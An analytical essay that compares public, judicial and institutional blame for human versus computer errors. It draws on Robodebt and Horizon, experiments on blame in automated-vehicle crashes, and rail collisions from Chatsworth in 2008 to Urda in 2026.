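When Justice Bernard Murphy of Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth* in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them. The government agreed to refund the money, cancel the remaining debts and pay a further A$112 million. In September 2025, after a Royal Commission had shown how much officials knew, it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

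Horizon had faults, but the Robodebt software did the calculation that officials had specified, so a more reliable computer would have produced the same false debts. The error was to treat someone's average income as proof of what they earned in a particular fortnight. A clerk with a calculator could have made the same error, but automation allowed it to be repeated 20,000 times a week.

### Belief or convenience

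Officials may have trusted these systems as the pilots trusted the false engine fire message, or they may have accepted the output because checking it was expensive and the answer suited them. The two explanations predict different reactions when someone shows officials that the output is wrong. Those who honestly believed the machine would be expected to start checking it, while those who found it convenient have a reason to keep the error quiet.

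By that test, convenience explains more of what happened at senior levels. The staff who discussed the Horizon fault in 2010 were worried about who would hear of it. In 2014, before the Australian scheme started, the government's welfare department had legal advice that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. But the scheme was expected to save over A$1 billion, and it went ahead. Averaging continued until late 2019, when the government was about to lose a court case over it.

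Belief in the system better explains the actions of people with less money at stake. The judge who dismissed June Tooby's argument had nothing to gain from the Post Office's accounts. Many investigators, jurors and neighbors had no reason to suspect the system, particularly since the Post Office told sub-postmasters and courts that it was sound. They mostly trusted the Post Office, and might also have believed a human bookkeeper with the same backing. Williams's phrase "knew or at the least should have known" is consistent with both explanations.

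An institution can accept a computer's output because it is convenient, without anyone lying. Sub-postmasters paid for Horizon's errors, so the Post Office had less financial reason to pay for checks. It even gained money when a sub-postmaster made good a false shortfall, as the Australian government did when someone paid a false debt. An institution with these incentives will check far too little, however well its staff understand computers. The Post Office would probably have found Horizon's faults sooner if those faults had credited sub-postmasters with £24,000 at a time.

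This weakens both cases as evidence that people trust computers more than each other. The English presumption is better evidence for the reliance claim in one respect, because the law itself treats computers and people differently. A prosecutor whose bookkeeper accuses someone of theft normally has to bring the bookkeeper to court, where the defense can ask about earlier mistakes, whereas the court presumes that a computer has made none. But Parliament and the courts adopted the presumption largely to save trouble, so it shows how institutions treat computer records, not how much anyone believes them.

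The Post Office's more recent conduct is hard to explain as faith in software. It has objected to the first appeal over a Capture conviction, and in June 2026 an influential group told it there was a "clear case" that such convictions were unsafe, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'*. There may be other evidence in that case. But the woman whose conviction is being appealed has died, and Beamish told the Lords that her elderly husband now has to wait while the Post Office spends public money opposing him.

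## Whether people blame a machine and a person differently for the same mistake

Investigators and courts did not accept that the Horizon computer system had made a mistake, so they blamed the sub-postmasters for the shortfalls it showed. The claim that people blame a machine and a person differently for the same accident is about people who know what went wrong. Psychologists usually test this claim with invented stories, mostly about car crashes. They vary whether a person or a machine made the mistake, keep the damage the same, and ask readers who was responsible.

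### Cause, blame, punishment and payment

"Responsible" can mean having caused harm, deserving blame, deserving punishment or owing compensation, and measuring one of these in an experiment doesn't establish the others. A signaller who has a stroke and falls against the controls may cause a collision, but nobody would blame them. People would blame a signaller who was drunk on duty, yet some might see no point in prison if the signaller's own child died in the crash. A railway may have to compensate its passengers even if none of its staff did anything wrong.

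A program can cause a collision, and its maker can pay for the damage, but it's hard to say what punishing a program would involve. People who say they blame the program may mean only that it caused the collision. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) compare this with a forest fire, which we can blame for driving people from their homes without wanting to punish anyone.

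### When a person and a machine share the driving

In the five studies by Awad and colleagues, people read about a car that had killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to watch and step in. In some stories the person drove and the machine watched, as with Toyota's Guardian system, while in others the machine drove and the person watched, as with Tesla's Autopilot.

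In some cases, only one driver made a mistake. The main driver kept the car on a safe course, but the second driver took over and steered it into the pedestrian. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, on 100-point scales. In the first study, which had 786 participants, the driver who made the mistake was rated about 64 points higher than the one who didn't. Whether that driver was a person or a machine changed the ratings by only about two points, a difference that was not statistically reliable.

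In the other stories, both drivers made a mistake. The main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver did nothing about it. People blamed the machine less than the person in these stories. For failing to swerve, the machine scored 75.6 when it drove alone, 59.5 when it was the main driver and a person was the second, and 48.5 when a person was the main driver and it was the second.

People were more lenient toward the machine when the other culprit was a person than when it was another machine. The first study also included an imaginary car with two machine drivers, and the main machine driver scored 68.0 if its partner was a machine and 57.2 if its partner was a person. So the machine's score did not fall just because there was another driver to share the blame.

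These scores average answers about blame with answers about cause, so we can't tell from them whether people blamed the machine less or merely thought it a less important cause. Some of the scores also average answers about the car with answers about the company that made it.

The size of the difference also varied a great deal between the studies:

| Study | Participants | Story | Extra points for the person when both erred |
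|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Plain description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Plain description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Imitation news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Imitation news article | 2.6 |

The first four studies recruited people from a website where they do small tasks for pay, while the fifth used a sample chosen to represent the American public. The fifth found the smallest difference, about a quarter of the fourth study's, although both used the same articles. The result for the choice between one pedestrian and five is also uncertain. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), an earlier version of the paper that analyzed more of the participants and used a slightly different method, found no reliable difference for that choice. So Americans probably do blame the person more when both fail, but perhaps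 only a little more.

Nobody has established why people blame the machine less. In the earlier version of the paper, participants rated people and machines as equally competent drivers, so a belief that machines drive worse does not explain the difference. Awad and colleagues suggest that people find a voluntary act a better explanation of an event than a physical cause, and are unsure whether a machine's behavior is a voluntary act or a physical cause.

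### Blame for a driver who had little chance

Research on complacency found that people supervising a reliable machine are often looking elsewhere when it fails. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether the public takes this into account when assigning blame. Their 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time, then encountered a situation it could not handle and signalled the driver to take over immediately. The driver didn't, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been paying attention, using the car's entertainment system or daydreaming.

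Participants understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to prevent the crash. But they held distracted drivers about ten points more responsible than attentive ones. They held daydreamers about as responsible as drivers who had chosen to look at a screen. They rated the car's responsibility about 65 points lower than the driver's, and the manufacturer's about 56 points lower.

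Beckers and colleagues think this is unreasonable, because people who are less able to prevent a harm should be held less responsible for it. That principle is too simple for a driver who decides to read the news, because that driver, like a drunk driver, chose to do something that made them less able to prevent it. It is more convincing for a driver who daydreams. The experiment asked about responsibility in a broad sense that included legal duties, so some participants may just have been stating the rule that a driver must always be ready to take over.

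### When the machine makes the only mistake

Other experiments compare a crash caused by a machine with the same crash caused by a person, and most find that people judge the machine more harshly. The Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (2021) describes a set of these experiments led by Peng Liu of Tianjin University. In the stories they used, either the automation or the human driver of a partly automated car caused a crash. People considered the crash more severe and less acceptable when the automation caused it, whether the victim was injured or killed. They also assigned more blame to the automation and its maker, and wanted the victim to receive more compensation.

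Liu attributes the difference to the stronger negative feelings that crashes caused by automation arouse, which then affect the other judgments. The answers about compensation partly support this. A broken leg hurts just as much whoever caused the crash, so people who want to pay the victim more when automation caused it must be responding to something besides the injury.

Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) examined whether people excuse a driver's mistakes in situations that are hard for that kind of driver, human or automated (*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*). An automated car can react faster than a person when someone jumps into the road, but a person may cope better with something new, such as having to cross the center line illegally to get past a stationary vehicle. If people took this into account, they would blame the machine less than the person for mistakes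 in new situations and more for mistakes in situations that call for quick reactions.

In both of Franklin and colleagues' studies, participants blamed the machine more than the person, but the difficulty of the situation affected blame far more than who was driving. In the second study, which had 317 participants, blame averaged about 73 points out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in new ones and 47 in complex ones. The researchers concede that the difference between machine and person may look small by comparison.

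They also tested whether people blame machines more because they expect more of them. Participants said they had been more inclined to expect a mistake from the machine than from the person, which seems to refute this explanation. But the experimenters asked this after participants had read five stories in which the driver crashed, so the answers may reflect hindsight. People who trusted self-driving cars more also blamed them slightly more, which fits the idea that people are less forgiving when something they trusted fails. However, trust explained less than 3% of the variation in blame.

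In *Who is to blame for crashes involving autonomous vehicles?*, 396 people divided blame for a collision between a vehicle and a pedestrian among five parties. When the vehicle was fully automated, they put much of the blame on its manufacturer and the government, and little on its user.

### Judges and a self-driving taxi

Judges have more practice than the public at setting feelings aside. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) reports how 967 sitting judges, nearly all of them American, responded to hypothetical cases. In one case, a taxi hit a pedestrian who was glancing at her phone while crossing where she shouldn't have been. Glare from a mirrored building had caused an error by either a human driver or a self-driving taxi's sensors, depending on the version. The judges read that the two kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

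On average, the judges assigned 52% of the fault to the self-driving taxi and 43% to the human-driven one. This difference can decide whether the pedestrian receives any money, because in the three states where the judges sat, an injured person who bears more than half the fault receives nothing. The pedestrian would have recovered some money under 67% of the judges' decisions if the taxi drove itself, compared with 51% if a person drove it.

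Some versions gave the human driver a name. Judges assigned 39% of the fault to Brad, 43% to DeShawn and 47% to Bonnie. The difference between Bonnie and the self-driving taxi was not statistically significant, so being a machine did not increase blame much more than having a woman's name did.

Other judges had to decide how much a taxi company that had accepted liability should pay for a pedestrian's pain and suffering. They awarded an average of $330,000 if the taxi drove itself and $256,000 if a person drove it. The median was $100,000 either way, so the difference in averages came from the extremes. For example, 21 judges awarded nothing when a person drove, compared with nine when the taxi drove itself. A taxi company would pay in both versions, so a general dislike of corporations is unlikely to explain the difference.

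### Intentions and outcomes

The largest set of comparisons goes well beyond cars. Hidalgo and colleagues (2021), in *How Humans Judge Machines*, gave dozens of short stories to 5,904 Americans. In each story, either a person or a machine did something, such as digging up a grave by accident. Participants rated how harmful, how intentional and how morally wrong the action was. The researchers then fitted a model to the ratings, which run from 0 to 1:

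wrongness = a × harm + b × intention + c × (harm × intention)

Leaving out a constant, their estimates were:

| | a (harm) | b (intention) | c (harm × intention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a machine | 0.345 | −0.168 | 0.303 |
| Judging a person | 0.182 | −0.163 | 0.513 |

When an action seems wholly unintended, going from no harm to the greatest harm adds 0.345 to the wrongness of a machine's action, but only 0.182 to that of a person's. When the harm is as great as possible, going from no intention to full intention adds 0.350 for a person and 0.135 for a machine. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo sums this up by writing that people judge humans "by their intentions and machines by their outcomes".

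If this is right, the signaller who forgot the train has an excuse that the software lacks, because people give a lot of weight to a person having meant no harm. But the model depends on an assumption that the researchers call heroic. Participants' ratings of harm and intention also changed with who had acted. For instance, they rated the same car accident as slightly more harmful when the car was driverless. The model may therefore misstate how much of the difference comes from intention.

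Although people judged the machine more harshly in some stories, they usually judged the person more harshly in stories about unfair treatment, such as discrimination. They also held the organization more responsible when it used a machine than when a person did the work, which counts against the claim that blame for an accident disappears once a computer is involved.

### What people imagine could have gone differently

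Charles Naquin and Terri Kurtzberg reached nearly the opposite result in an older experiment, published in 2004 as *Human Reactions to Technological Failure*. According to Aerossurance's *Psychology of Blame*, an article on an aviation safety website, participants read an invented news report of a train collision that had injured scores of people. Some read that a technical failure had caused it, and others that the driver had made an error. Those who read about the technical failure held the train company less responsible.

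Naquin and Kurtzberg attributed this to what people imagine after an accident. People can easily picture a driver looking up a second earlier and braking, which makes the collision seem avoidable. People who read about a technical failure had fewer such thoughts. Aerossurance concludes that human error leaves people more aggrieved and less forgiving, but the experiments measured how accountable people held the organization, not how angry they were with the driver.

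This supports the escape version, because a railway that could attribute a collision to its computers would be blamed less. But the "technical failure" in the news report was a breakdown, much like a snapped cable. Recent stories describe a machine that drives, sees and decides, and readers can imagine such a machine acting differently.

People can also imagine a person in the machine's place. *Public Perception and Autonomous Vehicle Liability*, a paper listed on the website of PAVE (2023), a group that promotes public understanding of automated vehicles, studied accidents in which the self-driving car was not at fault. PAVE reports that the human occupant's lack of control stood out to people, and that they spontaneously imagined versions of the accident in which the occupant had more control. Imagining this makes the absence of a human driver look like a defect, even though a person might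 have done no better.

Other studies found that people judge automated cars harshly even for crashes that others caused. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe one by Liu and two co-authors in which people reacted more negatively to crashes involving self-driving cars even when those cars had not caused them. In another, participants in a driving simulator had a crash that was clearly another car's fault. Those who drove blamed the other car, while those who used an automated system blamed the system. Hidalgo and colleagues included a similar story, in which a pedestrian runs out in front of a supermarket's vehicle. People liked the human driver better than the driverless car and judged the human's action more favorably. These results are harder to justify than blame for a mistake, since the machine hadn't made one.

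### Why the results differ

Some of these results conflict less than they seem to. In cases where both drivers failed, Awad and colleagues compared the machine with the person in the same car, while Liu compared one crash with another. Someone can think a crash is worse because automation was involved and still put most of the blame on the person who was supposed to be watching the automation.

The results do conflict for cases where only one driver made a mistake. Liu's participants blamed the machine more than the person, but those of Awad and colleagues blamed the two about equally. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) also found no difference in three studies with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a person and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed whichever of the two had broken a norm. When they blamed one more,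 they blamed the other less, and this effect was the same for people and machines.

How excusable the mistake was may account for part of this. In the one-mistake story that Awad and colleagues used, a driver took over a car that was on a safe course and steered it into a pedestrian. This is very hard to excuse, and the driver scored over 80 out of 100 whether human or machine. In several of the studies that found harsher judgment of machines, the driver had an excuse, such as glare or a falling tree. People may accept such excuses more readily from a person because they can imagine being dazzled themselves. The second study by Franklin and colleagues fits this explanation, since the machine clearly received more blame in new and complex situations but not in simple ones. Their first study fits less well, because the machine received more blame in simple situations too.

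This suggests that the public would judge the software somewhat more harshly in the two imaginary railway accidents, because people can relate more easily to forgetting something important than to leaving out a line of signalling data. But if a signaller had been supervising the software and missed its error, people would probably blame the signaller more.

### From invented crashes to real ones

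Awad and colleagues expected juries to be too lenient toward carmakers when both the driver and the automation fail, and argued that national safety laws might have to make up for it. As a precedent, they pointed to American carmakers before the 1960s, who had little to fear from lawsuits by people injured inside their cars because people blamed the driver. The carmakers improved their designs only after new laws required cars to protect their occupants in a crash.

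The argument is plausible, but a difference of 2.6 points in the most representative sample is weak evidence for it. Unlike the participants, jurors hear witnesses and experts for days, have to agree with each other, and in many cases must divide the fault so that it adds up to 100%. Someone who rates a driver and a carmaker on separate scales can give them 70 and 60, which add up to more than 100.

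The studies of judges are more realistic, since the participants were real judges and some of them had to divide the fault. But the cases were still invented and only a few paragraphs long. More than a fifth of the judges who were asked to set damages gave no figure, and many noted that they had too little information. With full medical records, judges might be less influenced by their feelings about self-driving cars.

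Awad and colleagues cite press coverage of a fatal 2016 crash in which neither Tesla's Autopilot nor the driver braked for a truck. A rumor quickly spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators found no evidence for it. The researchers see this as a sign that their results hold outside the laboratory. But crashes like this one had prompted their question, so it is a weak test of their results.

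Franklin and colleagues argue that a small bias could grow in public debate. If slightly more than half of journalists are inclined to blame the machine, most articles will tend to blame it, and readers who adopt the majority view of the people around them will increase the bias further. They did not test this prediction. The same process would magnify a small bias against drivers.

Naquin and Kurtzberg tested their result on a real event. During an internet outage at their university, they handed out questionnaires about the computing department. Some people read that the suspected cause was a computer fault, and others read that it was human error. Again, people held the department less responsible for the computer fault. But nobody was hurt in the outage, and people may be much less forgiving of a computer that has killed someone.

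## How train collisions blamed on people and on computers were handled

People who read about an invented crash in a study know from the start who made the mistake. After a real collision, investigators may need years to find out, while managers, ministers and prosecutors have to act within days. Real accidents are therefore poor experiments, but unlike questionnaires, they show what railways and courts do after a collision.

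Official reports attributed three of the collisions compared here mainly to a driver or signaller, and three mainly to equipment or software. Two more, both in 2026, involved both people and equipment. For each collision, this section describes the cause investigators found, who faced consequences for it, how long the railway stopped running trains or using the equipment, and what the railway changed.

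### How railways keep trains apart

A car driver can usually stop within the distance they can see. A train driver often can't, because steel wheels grip steel rails weakly. If a train slows at a steady rate a from a speed v, it needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

A passenger train that brakes at 0.7 meters per second squared, a plausible figure, needs about 550 meters to stop from 100 km/h and 2,200 meters from 200 km/h. So railways divide a line into sections and normally let only one train into each at a time. A signal at the entrance shows red while a train is inside, and the signals before it show yellow so that drivers start braking early.

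The signals depend on equipment that detects trains. In a track circuit, a small current runs along the rails to a relay, an electric switch. A train's wheels connect the two rails, so the current no longer reaches the relay, which then marks the section as occupied. A broken wire or a power cut has the same effect, so most faults stop trains that could safely have continued. Engineers call this a right-side failure. A wrong-side failure makes an occupied line look clear, as the missing data did at Milton Keynes.

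The interlocking, once a frame of levers and now usually a computer, keeps a signal at red if the section of track beyond it is occupied or another train has permission to use it. The signaller (a dispatcher in some countries) chooses routes from those the interlocking allows.

None of this helps if a driver passes the red signal, so many railways add equipment in the cab. Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn as the train approaches a yellow or red signal, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't press a button within a few seconds. A driver who presses it can still pass the red signal. Stronger systems brake any train that passes one. The most complete systems continuously monitor the train's speed and brake if it is going too fast to stop in time.

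Trains still have to move when the equipment breaks down, so a signaller can authorize a driver to pass a red signal, using a special light, a radio call or a written message. This removes most of the protection, and the passengers' safety then depends on the signaller and driver understanding each other.

### Chatsworth, Bad Aibling and Tempi

On September 12, 2008, a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on. Twenty-five people died, including the commuter train's driver, who had sent his last text message 22 seconds before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, concluded that he missed the signal because he was texting.

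The train's conductor and other witnesses said the signal had been green, which at first gave some reason to suspect the equipment. The NTSB tested the signals, found nothing wrong with them and concluded that the signal had been red. The investigators trusted the equipment over human witnesses, but only after checking it, unlike the courts in the Horizon cases.

Nobody could punish the driver, but the commuter railway and the contractor that employed him paid $200 million, the legal maximum at the time for a single American rail accident. Trains were using the line again within days, but the national response was large. Regulators soon restricted train crews' use of phones, and 34 days after the crash the president signed a law requiring positive train control, which brakes a train automatically before it can pass a red signal. Congress had already been working on the bill, and the NTSB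 had wanted such systems since 1990, so Chatsworth sped up a change that was already under way. Railways finished the work in 2020, on about 57,500 miles of line, at a cost of well over $10 billion.

On February 9, 2016, two regional trains collided on a single-track line near Bad Aibling, in Bavaria, Germany, killing 12 people. The line already had automatic braking, and the interlocking was holding one train at a red signal because the other had permission to use the track. The signaller, who had been playing a game on his phone, overrode it by switching on a substitute signal, a pattern of white lights that lets a driver pass a red signal without setting off the automatic brakes. When he realized his mistake, he made an emergency call, but he chose the wrong function on the radio and the call did not reach the drivers.

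A court sentenced the signaller to three and a half years in prison for negligent homicide and bodily harm. The line reopened within weeks, and signallers elsewhere kept the power to override a red signal, because a railway can hardly work without it. The most obvious technical lesson was that the emergency radio had made it easy to call the wrong people.

In the Bad Aibling collision, the equipment was right and the signaller disregarded it, which is hard to reconcile with the view that trust in computers causes accidents. In Parasuraman and Riley's terms, the signaller's action was disuse of the machine, at least during the critical few minutes.

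On February 28, 2023, the stationmaster at Larissa in Greece sent a passenger train north on the track that a southbound freight train was using. The trains ran toward each other for about 12 minutes and collided at Tempi, killing 57 people. The equipment that might have corrected the mistake was missing, as a 2014 contract to restore signalling and remote control on the line was years late and the automatic braking system did not work. Greece's accident investigators reported in 2025 that the stationmaster's error had occurred in a railway with long-standing failures of training, staffing and maintenance.

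Police arrested the stationmaster within a day, and the transport minister resigned. Greece stopped most of its passenger trains for about three weeks, partly because railway workers were on strike over safety. Prosecutors later widened the case well beyond the station, and a court scheduled 36 people to stand trial in March 2026. European prosecutors separately charged officials over the signalling contract.

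### Fort Totten and the return to manual driving

The Washington Metro opened in 1976 with trains that could drive themselves. An operator sat in the cab, worked the doors and could take over, but in normal service the automatic system set the speed and stopped the train at stations. The system used track circuits to detect which sections of track were occupied.

On June 17, 2009, workers replaced a component of a track circuit near Fort Totten station. From then on, the circuit missed nearly every train. The NTSB found that a transmitter was producing an unwanted signal, which leaked through the equipment rack to the receiver. This signal imitated the one that normally arrives through the rails when the section is empty, so the relay showed the section as clear.

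For five days this did no visible harm. A train that the circuit did not detect received a command to stop, but most trains were moving fast enough to roll into the next section, where the equipment detected them again. On June 22, an operator was driving a train by hand, more slowly than usual, and it stopped entirely inside the faulty section. The train behind was under automatic control, and the system commanded a speed of 55 mph. Its operator hit the emergency brake when the stopped train came into view, but there was not enough room to stop. She and eight passengers died.

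The *Associated Press* reported that investigators wanted to know why "a computerized system failed to halt an oncoming train". Foresight Institute's *Moral Railroads*, a short comment on that report, argued that the crash had nothing to do with the morality of machines. It said that nobody had wanted the crash, so the cause was incompetence in design, management or maintenance. That is a fair description of the cause but a poor argument against blaming anyone, since the signaller at Bad Aibling went to prison for a collision he had not wanted either.

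Much of the NTSB's report on the 2009 collision concerns people's actions. In 2005, a similar fault had left a train undetected in a tunnel near Rosslyn, and operators had avoided a collision by applying the brakes themselves. Metro's engineers then devised a better test for track circuits, but Metro didn't make it routine. The NTSB listed this failure among the causes of the 2009 collision, along with the faulty circuit modules. The control center also had software that raised an alarm when a train disappeared from a circuit, but there were thousands of these alarms a week, and staff had stopped treating them as urgent.

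Nobody was prosecuted. Metro's general manager announced his resignation seven months after the crash. The NTSB criticized the manufacturer, Metro's board and the bodies that were supposed to oversee them. Congress later gave federal officials the power to regulate the safety of metros.

Trains were running past Fort Totten again within days, but operators drove all of them by hand. Metro intended this as a precaution until it had dealt with the suspect circuits. It brought automatic driving back on the Red Line in 2015, stopped using it about two years later, and restored it there in December 2024. The other lines followed in 2025. Apart from those two or so years on the Red Line, manual driving had lasted more than 15 years.

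Manual driving was a strange remedy for this fault, because operators still received their speed limits from the track circuits and the automatic brakes still relied on the same information. An operator driving by hand behind the undetected train would also have seen a speed limit of 55 mph. Driving by hand did require operators to look ahead continuously, which might have saved a second or two. To address the real problem of detecting lost trains, Metro replaced modules and checked its circuits' records far more often.

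Manual driving also had risks. Federal inspectors later counted dozens of times that Metro's operators had driven past red signals. Metro retrained and disciplined operators, but did not stop them from driving. It seems to have demanded better evidence of safety to let the computer drive again than to let people keep driving. But distrust can't explain all 15 years. Metro also had a large backlog of repairs, replaced much of its fleet and had to satisfy a new safety regulator before it switched the system back on.

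### Wenzhou and Joo Koon

On July 23, 2011, lightning damaged signalling equipment near Wenzhou, in eastern China. The equipment kept using the last data it had received before the fault, when the section of track had been empty, although it should have treated the loss of fresh data as a sign of danger. As a result, a signal showed green with a train beyond it. The lightning had also made that train brake to a halt, and its driver needed more than seven minutes to get it moving again. It was travelling at 16 km/h when a second high-speed train hit it at 99 km/h, killing 40 people.

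The State Council, China's cabinet, published its investigation that December. It blamed serious design flaws in the equipment, officials who had approved it without proper checks, and railway staff who responded badly after the lightning strike. It listed 54 people for punishment, including a former railway minister whom the government had already removed on suspicion of corruption. The government had dismissed three senior managers of the regional railway within a day of the crash, long before anyone could have known about the data.

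Trains ran over the viaduct again about a day and a half after the accident. There was a public outcry, especially because workers had buried part of the wreckage. In August the government suspended approvals for new high-speed lines and slowed many trains. China's railways did not run at 350 km/h again until 2017, although some of the speed reductions came before the collision.

The collision at Joo Koon station in Singapore on November 15, 2017, killed nobody and injured 38 people. The railway was replacing its signalling, and the old and new systems had to work together. The new software surrounded each train with a protected zone that other trains could not enter. As one train passed a faulty piece of the old equipment, the software wrongly removed part of that protection. When that train later stood at Joo Koon, the system treated it as having three cars instead of six. The train behind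 stopped about ten meters away, then moved forward at low speed and hit it.

Thales, the supplier, apologized, and no prosecutions were reported. The authorities closed the extension beyond Joo Koon for a few days and then ran it separately, with buses across the gap, so that no train had to pass between the two signalling systems. They dealt with the software fault by finishing the installation of the new signalling, and restored through trains in late May 2018, once it worked along the whole line.

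### Bedford and Urda

On June 19, 2026, a train from Nottingham to London stopped unexpectedly south of Bedford. Railnews' *Bedford crash train had passed red signal* (2026) explains that a fault in the train's Automatic Warning System (AWS) equipment had applied the brakes. The track circuit detected the stopped train, and the interlocking turned the signal behind it red. A train from Corby then passed the red signal and hit the stopped train. The Corby train's driver died.

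The stopped train had suffered a right-side failure, and the signalling then worked correctly. According to Gordons LLP's *RAIB releases publication on collision between two passenger trains* (2026), the Corby train passed two yellow signals before the red one. The collision injured 162 people, 102 of whom needed hospital treatment.

In October the Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), Britain's rail accident investigator, gave more detail in an interim report. Black Cat Radio's *RAIB issues interim report into the train crash near Elstow* reports that the train passed the red signal at 58 mph and was accelerating. The driver first braked about ten seconds before the impact, at 76 mph, and the train had slowed to about 50 mph when it hit. If it slowed steadily, it would have needed roughly another 215 meters to stop, so braking six or seven seconds earlier would have stopped it in time.

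RAIB has not yet explained why the driver passed the signal. In June it could not say what indication the AWS had given him, Vibe 107.6 reported in *Train driver who died in crash that injured 100 passed red signal*. The indication matters because a driver who silenced a horn made a different mistake from one who never heard it. The interim report also describes technical faults, missed warnings and alarms that people did not recognize, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Bedford train crash report highlights technical faults and missed warnings*. In June the regulator ORR (2026) announced a separate investigation under health and safety law, which could lead to the prosecution of a company.

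The order in which these facts came out may have influenced who got the blame. RAIB sensibly starts with the immediate event, which is usually something the driver did, and works outward to its causes. In June, CNA's *Driver killed in UK train collision passed red signal* (2026) and Vibe 107.6 both mentioned the driver in the headline. Hutchinson's October headline mentioned the technical faults instead. Anyone who stopped following the story in June would remember it as a driver's mistake, though three headlines are weak evidence that the order affected blame.

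The Spanish collision was far worse. On October 28, 2026, a high-speed train run by Renfe, the state operator, hit the back of a stationary train from the rival company Iryo outside Urda station, in Toledo province. *AITAT details Urda accident in first report* (Bustos, 2026) summarizes the first note from Spain's new accident investigation authority, AITAT, which put the provisional toll at 69 dead and more than 200 injured, out of 538 people on the two trains.

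LZB, the system that continuously monitors trains on the line and can brake them, failed at 08:31. Trains halted for a time, and then the control center let them continue under ordinary lineside signals and exchanged written messages with the drivers. At 08:53 the Renfe train, traveling at an estimated 160 to 200 km/h, struck the Iryo train, which was standing at the signal before the station. Euronews' *Primer informe de Urda* (2026) reports that 63 km of line had lost its protection, and that AITAT traces the dangerous situation to the LZB fault.

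AITAT's note describes a chain of failures, instructions and actions, without drawing conclusions about any person. Others were quicker to do so. On the day of the crash, the police questioned the control center worker who had been regulating traffic, and the transport minister, Óscar Puente, called the order to resume "inexplicable" (RTVE, *La Guardia Civil interroga al operario del centro de control*, 2026). A day later, AITAT had not yet interviewed any drivers or signallers, because they were not fit to be interviewed. Kent wrote in *What caused the deadly train crash in Spain?* (2026) that the authorities blamed both a computer system failure and apparent human error.

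Renfe said that its train had authorization to proceed and had followed its instructions, according to González (2026), in *Double failure revealed in Toledo train disaster*. This account differs from the minister's but is compatible with it. If Renfe is right, the driver relied on a person's instructions much as people rely on computers, according to the reliance claim. Mercadal (2026), in *La Guardia Civil interroga al operario de Adif que controlaba el tráfico*, reports that the system was showing the track as occupied when the train received its authorization. Investigators have not confirmed this. If they do, Urda will resemble Bad Aibling, where the equipment was right and a person overrode it.

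El Español's *Bajo la sombra de Transportes y con la plantilla a la mitad* (2026) refers to Puente's account of another driver that day who questioned what the control center said. The driver objected that trains could not run "normally", and the center told him he was right. Investigators are also checking whether earlier LZB failures led to similar situations, according to laSexta's *Los tres ejes que centran la investigación del accidente en Urda* (2026). If they did, the worker in October may have been following a routine that had always worked before.

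The judge ordered the police to collect the control center's communications and seize the trains' recorders, according to *Quién dio las órdenes, con qué información y bajo qué protocolo* (Arias, 2026). *La investigación del accidente ferroviario de Urda seguirá bajo secreto* (RTVC, 2026) reported that the court's investigation will remain secret until at least December 28. The public may therefore not learn before then whether anyone is a suspect. Puente had left the ministry by early November.

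### The collisions side by side

| Collision | Main cause | Consequences for individuals | Interruption | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatsworth, 2008 (25 dead) | Driver passed a red signal while texting | Driver died | Days, on one line | Phone restrictions; automatic braking by law |
| Bad Aibling, 2016 (12 dead) | Signaller overrode a red signal | Signaller went to prison | Weeks, on one line | Attention to the emergency radio |
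| Tempi, 2023 (57 dead) | Stationmaster sent a train onto the wrong track; no working protection | Stationmaster arrested; minister resigned; 36 people sent for trial | About three weeks, on most of the network | Pressure to finish the overdue signalling |
| Fort Totten, 2009 (9 dead) | Track circuit failed to detect a train; Metro neglected a better test | General manager resigned | Days for trains; over 15 years for most automatic driving | New circuit modules and checks; federal oversight |
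| Wenzhou, 2011 (40 dead) | Signalling design flaw; poor response by staff | 54 people listed for punishment | A day and a half | Lower speeds; pause in approving new lines |
| Joo Koon, 2017 (none dead) | Software removed a train's protection | No reported prosecutions | About six months for through trains | Completion of the new signalling |
| Bedford, 2026 (1 dead) | Train passed a red signal; technical faults also involved | Driver died | At least a week | Investigation continues |
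| Urda, 2026 (69 dead, provisional) | Protection failed; train then received authorization to proceed | Police questioned a control center worker | No reopening date after five weeks | Investigation continues |

### Did railways tolerate less from machines?

According to the intolerance version, a railway suspends one person after a human mistake but a whole system after a computer mistake. Washington fits this closely, because the railway ended automatic driving on every line after a fault in one circuit but kept manual driving despite dozens of passed signals. Singapore also fits, but less strikingly, because the authorities only separated two systems that did not work well together.

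After the Wenzhou collision, China had trains running through the site of the signalling failure in less than two days, when it could not yet have known which other stations had the same flaw. After the Tempi collision, Greece stopped most of its network over one stationmaster's mistake, because the public had learned that nothing would have corrected the same mistake at other stations. Both cases contradict the idea that a computer fault leads to a wider shutdown than a human mistake.

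The length of a closure is also a bad measure of tolerance. Near Bedford, workers had to lift the wreckage out by crane from a specially built road, and Gordons LLP reports that they had to replace about 600 meters of track. This work would have taken as long if a signal failure had caused the crash. The Madrid–Seville line remains closed because of both the damage and the investigation. El Español's *La AITAT despliega a técnicos aéreos y marítimos en Urda* (2026) reports that AITAT, whose railway branch is short of staff, was sending in its aviation and maritime specialists before the line reopened.

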